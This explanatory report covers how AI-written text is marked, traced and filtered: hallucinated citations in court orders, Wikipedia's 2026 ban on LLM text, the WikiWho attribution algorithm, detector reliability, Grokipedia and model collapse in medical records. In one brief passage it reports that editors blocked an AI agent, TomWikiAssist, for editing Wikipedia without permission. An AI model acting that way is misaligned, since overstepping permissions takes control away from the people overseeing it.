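Courts have dealt most firmly with lawyers. Under Federal Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, among other things, that its claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A judge can punish a violation without knowing whether AI caused it. In Vaquill's analysis, the median payment by US lawyers was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, including awards of the other side's legal fees. Two federal appeals courts indicated that lawyers might have received lighter penalties if they had been open about the problem.

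AI errors in a filing can also harm the client. Berg (2026), in *Alabama Justices Toss Case Over Atty's AI-Hallucinated Briefs*, reported that the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an appeal over inaccurate citations that the court attributed to AI.

Judges face much less risk. They are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so a litigant harmed by a faulty order has to ask for a correction, appeal, or file a misconduct complaint. Bruce Green, a legal ethics professor, told Bloomberg Law that judges can face sanctions for errors like those in Neals's opinion, because ethics rules require them to be competent and diligent. Neither judge's letter mentions a penalty for the judge himself.

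Some courts now require lawyers to certify their citations or disclose their use of AI. The first kind of rule is about accuracy and the second is about provenance:

| Court | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida Supreme Court | Filings must verify that the authorities exist and that the citations are accurate | Adopted May 2026 |
| Two judges in Fulton County, Georgia | Standing orders on AI and certifying citations, including in proposed orders | Issued mid-2026 |
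| Federal court, Northern District of Georgia | A standing order requires AI disclosure, with penalties up to losing the case | Undated |
| Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court | Certification rule for AI | Considered and declined |

The two Fulton County orders, both titled *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Emadi, 2026; Ellerbe, 2026), cover the way false citations entered Payne's order. Certification requires someone to check the citations but doesn't mark any text as AI-written.

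The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described interim guidance for federal judges and their staff, which it sent out on 31 July 2025, eight days after the two withdrawals. Under the guidance, judges and staff should verify everything AI produces and avoid delegating decisions to it. They should also consider whether to disclose their use of AI, but the choice is theirs. It is unclear whether a permanent policy has replaced the guidance. The office also acknowledged that it doesn't systematically track, at the national level, how judges respond to suspected AI use in filings.

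The proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, now on hold, wouldn't have affected either order, because it covers only what a party offers as evidence at trial.

Neals also put his ban on AI in writing, though that might not have stopped an intern who was already violating an oral ban. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attaches printouts of all cited cases. Wingate's approach should work better because it catches false citations whether a person or an AI wrote them.

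### Whether a signature is enough

Some might argue that rulings don't need AI marks because the judge who signs a ruling is responsible for all of it. A citation to a nonexistent case is equally wrong whether a chatbot or a clerk supplied it, and the remedy is the same. The Nebraska court took a similar view of lawyers, who must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. Requiring a label for any AI involvement could also make the label almost meaningless. Both judges wrote that their citation-checking tools contain AI, so nearly every order they issue would probably need one.

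A signature shows who must answer for an error, but not where the error came from or what else came from the same source. Without that information, the error is harder to trace and correct.

The two withdrawn orders give some support to both sides of the debate over marking AI-written text. Marking probably wouldn't have prevented the New Jersey error, because a declaration would have depended on an intern who was hiding the use of ChatGPT. In Mississippi, a label on the clerk's draft might have stopped someone from docketing it, but "not yet reviewed" would have worked as well as "AI-drafted". The opposing lawyers, who had a strong motive to check, found the errors without a mark and reported them within 22 days in one case and two days in the other.

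Anyone can look up a citation, but false statements of law are harder to spot when they aren't attributed to a particular case. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that lawyers in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, corrected an AI-revised brief by removing the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. If the lawyers had marked the AI's passages, the other side would have known which ones to recheck.

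The signatures were least useful for tracing the errors. In New Jersey and Mississippi, it took three months and a letter from a senator to learn that AI was involved. In Payne's case, the order stated that the prosecutor had prepared it, so the Georgia court knew whom to ask and had her admission a week after ordering an explanation. The court could also order a lawyer to answer, while the parties in New Jersey and Mississippi had no such power over a judge. The statement in the Georgia order helped trace the errors even though it didn't mention AI.

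Wingate has also maintained that the errors in his order didn't affect its "core legal reasoning". That may be true, but nobody outside his chambers can check without knowing which parts Perplexity drafted. A PDF could mark those parts paragraph by paragraph if the clerk's software had tracked them. A saved copy of Perplexity's output would also be enough, but neither judge mentioned keeping what the chatbot wrote.

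## English Wikipedia: a ban on AI text and a public edit history

Anyone can read every saved version of a Wikipedia article on its history page, but nobody outside the judges' chambers could do the same for the two withdrawn orders. Wikipedia needs such a history more than a court does, because nobody signs a Wikipedia article.

### The rule of March 2026

In 2025, English Wikipedia already had a short guideline telling editors not to use large language models to generate new articles "from scratch". An editor could still have a chatbot rewrite half of an existing article. Many editors saw the guideline as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

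Volunteers adopted a much stricter version on 20 March 2026, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. It prohibits using large language models (LLMs) to "generate or rewrite article content" in new or existing articles. The stated reason is that LLM text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. The policy most at risk is verifiability, which means a reader should be able to find the claim in the cited source. Workload was another reason. 404 Media quotes a complaint that more and more reports to administrators concerned LLMs and that editors "were being overwhelmed".

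Quartz gives the vote as 40 to 2, while other press reports give it as 44 to 2. Adair's "more than 40 editors" is consistent with both. Either way, a few dozen people decided the question for a site with many thousands of regular editors.

The rule has two exceptions. Editors may ask an LLM to suggest improvements to their own writing and use some of them after review, as long as the LLM adds no content of its own. According to the guideline, an LLM can go further than asked and change a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it. Editors may also use LLMs to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia if they know that language well enough to check the translation.

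The ban seems to have changed little since. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), published a week after the vote, quotes a narrower version that lets the LLM suggest "basic copyedits" instead of "refinements". By June, Wikipedia's page on large language models, a non-binding advisory essay, described the rule as a near-blanket ban.

Articles that follow the guideline can still contain AI-generated words. If an editor writes a sentence and accepts three one-word changes from a chatbot, the guideline doesn't require the editor to mark those words.

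Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models also warns that some people naturally write like an LLM, so style alone is not enough evidence to sanction an editor. It recommends checking whether the text follows the content policies and looking at the editor's other recent edits.

Each language edition makes its own rules. The German Wikipedia adopted a ban in February 2026 by a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

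### What the edit history records

Wikipedia saves each change as a revision, which stores the full text, the account name, the time and an optional summary written by the editor. Readers can compare any two revisions. Wikipedia's servers record the account and the time, so an editor can't misstate them the way a clinic could misstate who reviewed a note.

Like other edit histories, Wikipedia's shows which account added a paragraph but not what software produced it, and most account names are pseudonyms. It also doesn't record what happened before the save, so a reader can't tell whether the editor opened the cited sources.

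Wikipedia does clearly mark one kind of machine writing, the text added by programs called bots. Editors have been able to run bots since 2002, and each bot needs approval and has its own account. One of the first, rambot, turned US census data into thousands of short articles about towns, and anyone can look up what it added. When a person pastes in chatbot text, the edit history records it as that person's edit.

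AI agents that edit by themselves are closer to rambot. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reports that editors blocked an agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without permission. It quotes Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales as opposing direct editing by AI, though he thought agents could usefully alert editors to news they would otherwise miss.

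### Tracing each word to a revision

A popular article can have thousands of revisions, and comparing them by hand to find who added a phrase would take hours. WikiWho, an algorithm that Fabian Flöck and Maribel Acosta published in 2014, does this for every token in an article (here a token is a word or a punctuation mark). It goes through the revisions in order and treats each one as follows:

1. It splits the revision into paragraphs and looks for an identical paragraph in any earlier revision.
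2. It splits the paragraphs that have no match into sentences and looks for identical sentences.
3. It runs a diff on the tokens of the remaining sentences, comparing them with the unmatched text of the previous revision.
4. Tokens with a match keep the revision they originally came from. The rest belong to the new revision.

Suppose an article about a bridge has three revisions:

| Revision | Account | Text |
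|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | The bridge opened in 1932. It carries two lanes. |
| 2 | Ben | The bridge opened in 1932. It carries two lanes. Engineers praised its elegant design. |
| 3 | Carla | Engineers praised its elegant design. The bridge opened in 1932. It carries four lanes. |

Carla moved Ben's sentence to the top and changed "two" to "four". Her paragraph as a whole is new, so WikiWho goes on to the sentences. It finds the one about engineers in revision 2 and the one about 1932 in revision 1, and their tokens keep those origins. Only "It carries four lanes." goes to the diff, which matches everything in it except "four". The result for the current article is:

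| Tokens | Introduced in | Account | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1932." and "It carries … lanes." | Revision 1 | Ana | 10 |
| "Engineers praised its elegant design." | Revision 2 | Ben | 6 |
| "four" | Revision 3 | Carla | 1 |

An ordinary diff between revisions 2 and 3 would attribute six words to Carla, although Ben wrote five of them. In the same way, when clinicians rearrange a scribe's draft, a diff attributes the scribe's words to them.

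WikiWho can still make this mistake. If Carla had also changed "praised" to "admired", Ben's sentence would no longer have an exact match. WikiWho would then diff two sentences in swapped order, and a diff can line up only one of them. The diff would probably match Ben's sentence, which is longer, and WikiWho would credit Carla with all of "It carries four lanes."

The algorithm searches all earlier revisions of a page, so text that a vandal deletes and someone else restores keeps its original author. It doesn't search other pages, so if Ben had copied his sentence from another article, he would still appear as its author.

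If Ben's sentence came from a chatbot, WikiWho would still identify which six tokens he added and when, more precisely than any label on a clinic note or a court order, but it couldn't show that a chatbot wrote them. An editor who doubted the sentence could ask Ben, as the Georgia court asked the prosecutor in the Payne case, and check what else he had added.

Deleting an article removes its history from public view, though administrators can still see it. Copies on other websites usually don't include the history.

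### Marks that depend on honesty, and marks that depend on detection

Editors have added several kinds of mark to make up for what the history lacks.

| Mark | What it covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Edit summary that mentions an LLM | One edit | The editor's honesty |
| Template for AI translations in progress | A draft page | The editor's honesty |
| Warning banner | An article or section | Another editor's judgment |
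| Edit filter | One edit | Software that spots suspicious text |
| Paste warning | A passage, before the editor saves it | Traces that a chatbot leaves in copied text |
| Speedy deletion | A whole page | Clear signs of AI writing and an administrator's judgment |

An earlier copy of Wikipedia's page on large language models advises, but does not require, editors to mention in the edit summary any LLM that generated or modified their text. A proposed Wikipedia policy on large language models would have required editors to disclose their use of an LLM, including which model, and would have let others remove undisclosed LLM text on sight, but it never gained consensus.

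The ban has made disclosure less likely. An editor who writes "drafted with ChatGPT" in the edit summary is now admitting to breaking the rule and can expect to lose the text, so editors who break the ban have little reason to disclose it. Disclosure works better where AI use is allowed. Editors may keep a raw AI translation on a personal page or in draft space while working on it, but Wikipedia requires them to tag it immediately so that someone skilled in both languages can review it.

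The edit filter checks edits against set conditions and logs matching edits. It has checked for possible AI text since December 2025 and for citations that may come from a chatbot since September 2026. Wikipedia's visual editor also warns people who paste text containing metadata from a major chatbot. This warning became standard on the English edition on 24 September 2026 and on the others two weeks later. Retyping the text or removing the metadata would presumably avoid the warning.

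The banner reflects only the opinion of whoever adds it. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to remove some AI-written pages without the usual discussion, a process called speedy deletion. Typical evidence is a phrase addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Up to my last training update". Even a very high score from an AI detector isn't valid grounds for speedy deletion, according to 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*.

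Filter logs could be more useful combined with WikiWho. Each logged edit refers to one revision, and WikiWho can list which of that revision's words are still in the article. Together they could be used to mark individual words as suspected AI text, and the marks would stay on the right words as people edited around them. The marks would repeat the filter's mistakes, including any AI edits it missed.

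### How much of Wikipedia is AI-written

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of English Wikipedia was written by AI. The available estimates cover new articles or student work, and all of them rely on AI-text detectors.

| Source | Text tested | Detector | Share flagged | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks et al. | About 3,000 new English articles from August 2024 | GPTZero and Binoculars | Over 5% | Threshold set for 1% on older articles |
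| Wiki Education | 3,078 new articles from its programs, 2022 to 2025 | Pangram | 178 articles, or 5.8% | No article from before ChatGPT flagged |
| Wiki Education | Students' contributions, by mid-2026 | Pangram | Just above 10% | Known problems with lists and bibliographies |

Brooks et al. (2024) set their detectors so that they wrongly flagged 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The share flagged can then give a rough estimate of the true share. If a detector flags a share *f* of articles, has a false alarm rate *a* and catches a share *s* of AI articles, then the share that AI wrote is

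$$p = \frac{f - a}{s - a}$$

With *f* = 5% and *a* = 1%, *p* is about 4% if the detector catches every AI article and about 7% if it catches 60% of them. Brooks et al. describe their figures as lower bounds. The shares were lower for German, French and Italian articles. Flagged articles tended to be lower quality, and many promoted their author or took one side of a controversy.

The correction for detector errors matters even more when AI text is rare. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates, with this correction, that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026. Without it, the open detector used in the paper substantially overestimated the share for the years before commercial language models existed.

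Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and academics to edit, brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how half the staff spent a month in 2025 checking the 178 flagged articles. They found invented sources in only 7% of the articles, fewer than they expected. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification because they had plausible sentences citing real, relevant sources that didn't contain the claim.

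The volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup has found the same pattern. In one example from 林, an AI-written passage in an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French works that were off topic. The French one was about a different species.

Wiki Education's staff checked only flagged articles, and knew that they were flagged, so the result doesn't show how often students' own sentences fail verification. Wiki Education also gets Pangram free from its maker.

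Starting in the fall 2025 term, Wiki Education emailed participants whenever Pangram flagged their text. The earlier trend suggested that about 25% of participants would add AI text to live articles, but Pangram flagged only 5%. *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), published by Wiki Education, says the organization has no good way to measure what Pangram misses, which weakens this result. Some participants may have stopped using AI, and others may have learned to disguise it.

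### What a detector can show about one article

How reliable a flag is depends on the detector. At the settings Brooks et al. used, 5% of texts were flagged and the false alarm rate was 1%, so about one flag in five would be wrong. That error rate is far too high to accuse anyone based on a flag.

Pangram does much better on this measure. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested it on 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts, and it wrongly flagged one. If it were as accurate on Wikipedia articles, fewer than one of Wiki Education's 178 flags would be a false alarm. That is good evidence that a flagged article contains AI text, although nobody has shown that the error rate is the same for Wikipedia articles.

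A "fully human-written" label from Pangram is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Pangram gave that label to between 26.5% and 45.2% of the abstracts that LLMs had rewritten, depending on the field, and the share also varied strongly with the version of the LLM. An editor who used a chatbot to rewrite a paragraph would have a fair chance of avoiding detection.

AI text in Wikipedia edits may be harder to detect than the text in the usual tests. *WETBench* (2025) criticizes earlier work for assuming that people just ask a model to write about a topic. *TSM-Bench* (2026) uses more realistic requests, such as continuing an existing paragraph from a list of key points and retrieved source text. In that case, the human-written half of the paragraph and the sources would influence the AI's wording.

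Detectors are least convincing about individual sentences. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) found that Pangram labelled some identical sentences differently when the surrounding text changed. In another test, Pangram classified 93% of a published article as human, although the article included passages openly attributed to ChatGPT. Some of those passages were in sections that Pangram labelled human with high confidence. These few trials don't establish an error rate, but most Wikipedia articles are mixed documents too.

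A flag may correctly identify AI-written text but point to the wrong person. Some Wiki Education students were flagged because they had copied an AI-written section from the live article into their practice page to work on it. The practice page's history would show that the student added the text, and only the article's own history could show who added it first.

False accusations can be hard to undo. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article and having their formal complaints rejected. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, but a long-time editor has almost no way to prove that they wrote a sentence themselves. An edit history of many small saves would be better evidence than one of a few large pastes.

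Wiki Education's process doesn't require proof that AI wrote the text. Staff remove flagged text from live articles, then ask whoever added it to quote the passage in the source that supports each claim. If they can, the text may return. According to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Oliver Wunsch, an art historian who uses the system in his courses, has found a verifiability problem in every text it flagged. Staff use the flag to choose which text to check and the result of the check to decide what stays, so a false alarm takes some of an honest student's time but doesn't brand them a cheat.

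### Grokipedia

Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok, on 27 October 2025. It had 885,279 entries at launch, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025). Because the authorship of the whole encyclopedia is public, marking individual passages might seem unnecessary.

Many Grokipedia articles began as Wikipedia articles. Some carry the Creative Commons notice that Wikipedia's license requires, and *What did Elon change?* found these to be 90% similar to their Wikipedia counterparts on average. Labeling all of Grokipedia as AI-written would therefore be wrong for most of the words in those articles. The notice covers a whole article and doesn't show which parts Grok changed, but a reader could find the changes by running a diff against the Wikipedia version.

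At launch, pages also had a line stating that Grok had fact-checked them, a declaration by the system that produced the text. Readers could later suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them. A list of revisions would be less informative than Wikipedia's, because the same model makes every final decision and there is no second person to ask.

Studies disagree about Grokipedia's sources. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia relies more on academic and government sources than Wikipedia does, but uses a smaller share of sources that Wikipedia's editors consider reliable. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that Grokipedia had a smaller share of academic sources than Wikipedia in 69% of 1,000 matched pairs of heavily edited articles,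 and in 88% of 200 pairs on core topics from September 2026. The choice of articles and the way each study sorted sources could both explain the difference.

Grokipedia's entries cite about twice as many sources as Wikipedia's, but they are much longer, so they have fewer citations per 1,000 words. None of these figures directly measures accuracy. Wiki Education's 178 articles also mostly had real, relevant sources, and checking Grokipedia would likewise require comparing each sentence with its sources.

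When the Guardian asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions in January 2026, the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. A small set of questions chosen by one newspaper can't show how common such citations are. But readers who see an encyclopedia cited would have to know what Grokipedia is to realize that one AI model was relying on text from another.

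## What happens when unmarked AI records become training data

Readers can look up Grokipedia when a chatbot cites it, but no citation appears when a model learns from another model's text during training. Suppose a hospital trains a note-writing model on its own archive, which includes thousands of unmarked notes from ambient AI scribes. The new model will learn the scribes' patterns along with the clinicians', and the hospital will then add the new model's notes to the archive.

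In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained medical models only on what earlier models had written, the extreme case of this loop.

### Why a loop loses rare cases

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can occur when AI models train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in language models in 2024. *RAG Collapse* (2026) uses the example of a die to explain part of the cause. If someone rolls a fair die ten times, there is about a 16% chance that it never lands on 2. If that happens and they reweight the die to match those ten rolls, it will never land on 2 again.

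Medical records contain many rare outcomes. If one note in 1,000 mentions a particular drug reaction, and a model writes 1,000 notes that each have the same chance of mentioning it, there is a 37% chance that none of them will. A second model trained only on those notes would then have no example of the reaction. Real models also fit their training data imperfectly, which adds errors in each round of training.

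### Four generations of medical records

He and colleagues ran the loop as follows:

1. They trained a model on real records (generation 0), and it wrote the same number of artificial ones.
2. They took a fresh copy of the original base model, trained it only on the artificial records, and had it write a new set.
3. They repeated this until generation 4.

Every generation started from the same base model, so any decline must have come from the data rather than from training one model repeatedly.

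The experiments used 216,307 chest X-ray reports from a US hospital, 790 clinical notes from several specialties, and 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients at an eye clinic in Beijing. Most of the text experiments used versions of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Those on the eye-clinic notes used Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model.

One of their main measures was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. The model reads the text and gives a probability for each next word (strictly, each token). If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

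$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

Suppose a model reads "Keppra 500 mg BID" and gives the four words probabilities of 10%, 5%, 90% and 50%. Its perplexity is 4.6, roughly equivalent to choosing among four or five equally likely words each time. If the model has rarely seen "Keppra" and gives it a probability of only 0.01%, that one word raises the perplexity of the whole line to 26.

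The table shows the results for the 790 clinical notes. Perplexity is measured on real notes, so a high value means the model has become worse at predicting what clinicians write.

| Generation | Distinct words | Distinct medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes (baseline) | 18,970 | 656 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 80.7 |
| 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 213.6 |
| 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440.5 |
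| 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 786.6 |

Medical terms disappeared faster than ordinary words at first. Generation 1 used almost as many distinct words as the real notes but had lost 29% of the medical terms, so someone who checked only vocabulary size would have missed this loss.

In the radiology reports, the number of distinct words fell from 12,078 to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures, which are uncommon but important findings, no longer appeared in the sample from generation 4. In the eye-clinic notes, by contrast, the vocabulary more than tripled, but the new words were mostly irrelevant, and terms for the different types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%.

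He et al. also trained a model that writes reports from chest X-rays. Each generation trained on the same 9,781 real images, paired with reports written by the previous generation. The rate of false reassurance, in which a report declares no acute findings although the image shows a serious problem, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Using real images did not prevent this, because the model learned from reports that increasingly failed to reflect what the images showed.

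The exact X-ray figures need some caution. By generation 4, the researchers counted 95.2% of reports as normal but also counted a collapsed lung in 95.2% of images, which can't both be right. Their keyword search for critical findings looked for a negation only in the 30 characters before each keyword, so it could count "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax" as a collapsed lung. That wouldn't explain why they also report that detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%. Detection of other serious findings fell steeply, so the overall direction is more believable than any single percentage.

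Two physicians then edited 100 discharge summaries until each was clinically acceptable, without knowing which generation of the model had written them. The first model in this test was trained on real summaries, and the physicians still changed 56.8% of its text. They changed 65.4% of the next generation's text and an average of 87.6% for the last two, which left little reason to use the AI drafts.

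### How far the result carries over to real archives

The loop contained no human text after the first step, but a hospital archive has decades of older notes and keeps receiving new ones from clinicians who don't use an AI scribe. A model trained on the whole archive would learn from both.

Clinicians also edit AI drafts before the notes enter the archive, as the UC Irvine comparisons show, and their edits can put back details that the software lost. He and colleagues argue that their physician review shows this safeguard failing, because later generations stayed fluent while becoming less useful. But the physicians noticed the problem and rewrote most of the worst summaries. Nobody fed the corrected versions back into training, so the experiment doesn't show whether editing would have slowed the decline. It also doesn't test whether busy clinicians would sign a fluent draft without reading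 it.

The models were much weaker than the ones in commercial scribes. Physicians changed more than half of the text from a model trained on real summaries, while those in the UC Davis pilot changed 9% of the words in the median note. The two measures aren't identical, but the gap is large. The basic version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters.

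GPT-2 also wrote the radiology reports from only the prompt "Findings:", with no patient to describe, whereas an ambient scribe has a recording. This difference weakens the comparison less than it seems to, because the X-ray model had real images and still collapsed. So did a GPT-2 model that wrote discharge instructions from each patient's diagnoses and medications. Useful advice in those instructions, such as warning signs and follow-up appointments, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 instances per 1,000 words.

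Newer models show a milder version of the same tendency after a single pass. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) compared human-written notes with versions rephrased by three language models, in a project covering about a million notes. The rephrased notes were shorter and easier to read, but tended to omit terms for medical devices and anatomy. The size of the effect could be quite different for a scribe's draft, since it isn't a rephrased note.

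### Whether human data stops the decline

He et al. tested three remedies using GPT-2 and 5,000 radiology reports per generation. They mixed in real reports, added more AI reports, or filtered the mixture for quality.

| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports at generation 4 |
|---|---|
| AI reports only | 211.5 |
| AI reports only, growing to 25,000 | 346.6 |
| 25% real reports | 8.2 |
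| 25% real reports, with quality filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real reports | 6.8 |
| 75% real reports | 6.2 |

The starting point was about 5.4, so the first 25% of real data provided most of the protection. The figure for AI reports alone is very rough, with a standard deviation almost as large as the average, but the difference is too big to depend on its exact value.

Mixing in real data helped the models' writing much less. With 25% real data, the generated reports contained only 43 distinct words, fewer than the 62 from models trained only on AI text. Filtering raised the number to 93, compared with thousands at the start. He and colleagues recommend at least 50% to 75% real data. A model can apparently stay fairly good at recognizing real reports while writing reports that are nearly identical to each other.

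The quality filter kept the AI reports most like real ones and, to preserve unusual cases, the real reports least like the others. Both the filter and the mixing worked only because the researchers knew which reports were real. Adding more AI text, the one remedy that didn't need this information, made perplexity worse.

There is some theoretical reason to expect that old human records would help. Suppose each generation of a model estimates one number, such as the average Keppra dose, from a batch of notes, and the sampling error in a batch has variance v. If every generation discards the old batch and learns only from notes based on the last estimate, it adds a new error to the old ones. The variance after k generations is then kv, which grows without limit.

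If every generation instead keeps all the earlier batches, the new batch is only one of k, so its error counts for 1/k and adds v/k² to the variance:

$$v\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{k^2}\right) < \tfrac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v$$

The error never exceeds 1.64 times the original variance, even though the share of human notes shrinks toward zero. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues from this kind of result, and from experiments, that accumulating data avoids collapse rather than just delaying it. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the limit to many other statistical models. Hospitals usually keep old notes, so accumulation describes them better than the closed loop does.

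*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, but it compares training on mixed data with training on the same total amount of purely real data. It finds that collapse generally persists unless the AI share becomes vanishingly small, and that bigger models can be affected more. A hospital that adds AI notes to its human ones may keep its models from getting steadily worse and still end up with a worse model than if clinicians had written all the notes. *Position* (2025) attributes much of the dispute to conflicting definitions of collapse, and these two results are an example.

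Later work tries to model more realistic conditions. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds new human data in each round and finds that collapse doesn't occur if that data has enough weight in training. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that full replacement always leads to collapse, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) notes that formal analyses follow a single chain of models, while real collections mix the output of thousands, so it treats contamination like an infection that passes between models and datasets. Hospitals that use AI scribes from several vendors may keep more variety in their records than a single chain would, unless the scribes write in similar ways.

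### Small Wikipedias as a warning

Wikipedia editions in small languages are an example of contaminated training data. Many of these languages have little other text online, so an AI model may learn much of a language from the Wikipedia edition in that language. If volunteers fill that edition with uncorrected machine translations, the next translation model learns the mistakes, and people may then use it to add more articles.

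MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) describes how Kenneth Wehr began managing Greenlandic Wikipedia by deleting almost everything in it. Volunteers working on four African languages told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences had machine-translated parts. English Wikipedia's ban on AI text doesn't apply to any of these editions.

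The problem predates chatbots. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) found that machine translations dominate the translated web text in lower-resource languages where machine translation is available. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) showed that model builders can't assume Wikipedia is high quality outside English and a few other widely used languages.

Some evidence suggests that such text harms models even without a closed loop. According to *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024), earlier research on Arabic Wikipedias found that models trained on articles from bots or translation templates did worse than models trained on human-written articles. The Egyptian Arabic edition doesn't reliably show which articles came from templates, so the paper tries to identify them from their metadata. Template articles are much more repetitive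 than modern chatbot text, so a model trained on chatbot text might do better.

### How much AI text is in medical and legal collections

Measurements of AI-written text in medical archives are scarce. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that 8.6% of 315,242 notes in a network of emergency departments came from an AI scribe between May 2024 and June 2025. The paper's counts of AI notes don't all agree, so the share is approximate. Half of the clinicians used the scribe, and the share would rise considerably if they used it more often.

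Medical research papers contain far more AI text. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimated how much from ordinary words that language models overuse. For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, but the trend before ChatGPT predicted 33%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%, of abstracts must have had AI help. Combining many such words gives a tighter estimate.

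By this method, 89% of open-access biomedical papers in December 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing in at least one section. The estimate for random 255-word passages was about 40%, which is a better guide to how much AI-assisted text a model would learn from. The share was lowest in methods sections (32%) and highest in discussion sections (68%). The estimates could be too high if scientists have started to use the words chatbots overuse, or too low if they avoid those words.

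Among legal texts, the best figures are for complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. The Decoder reports on a study that ran the Pangram detector on 1,600 randomly chosen US federal complaints. The detector flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, 3.5% of those from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used a different method on complaints by people without lawyers, excluding those written on standard forms. He put the AI share at 13.9% since generative AI became widespread, after subtracting the rate found in earlier years.

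Complaints present one side's claims, so a model builder who wants reliable legal text would care more about rulings. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) mentions informal measurements of AI text in federal court opinions and clinical trial registries, but gives no percentages for either.

### What a mark is worth

A team can use marks to remove AI-written records before training. Suppose a share c of the records is AI-written and marks identify a share r of those. If the team discards every marked record, the AI share of what remains is

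$$\frac{c(1-r)}{c(1-r) + 1 - c}$$

With c = 0.4, marks that catch 90% of AI records reduce the share to 6%, and marks that catch half reduce it to 25%. The table applies the formula to three of the measurements. The web figure is the August 2026 estimate from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*.

| Collection | AI share before filtering | After, if marks catch 50% | After, if marks catch 90% |
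|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department notes | 8.6% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Web pages | 24% | 14% | 3% |
| Passages in biomedical papers | 40% | 25% | 6% |

To bring the last collection below 1% AI text, marks would have to catch 98.5% of the AI passages. Removing half of the AI text is useful, but most of the benefit comes from marking nearly all of it.

Old records limit how well marks can work. If half of a hospital's AI notes were written before its scribe started adding marks, r can't exceed 0.5, even if the hospital marks every later note. Dates can help, because notes from before 2022 are almost certainly free of chatbot text. He et al. used radiology reports from 2011 to 2016 as their human baseline. But a model trained only on old notes would have no information about newer drugs and treatments.

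Marks can also be too broad. HL7's AIAST label covers records in which software merely coded what a doctor had typed. If a share f of the human-written records has such a label, the team discards those too, and the formula becomes

$$\frac{c(1-r)}{c(1-r) + (1-c)(1-f)}$$

If 40% of a team's records are AI-written, and its filter removes 90% of those along with 30% of the human-written records, the remaining AI share is 9%. It would be 6% if the filter removed no human-written records.

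### What filtering throws away

Discarding a whole record also discards whatever the clinician added to it. In the example note, this would remove "500 mg", the only part a clinician is known to have checked.

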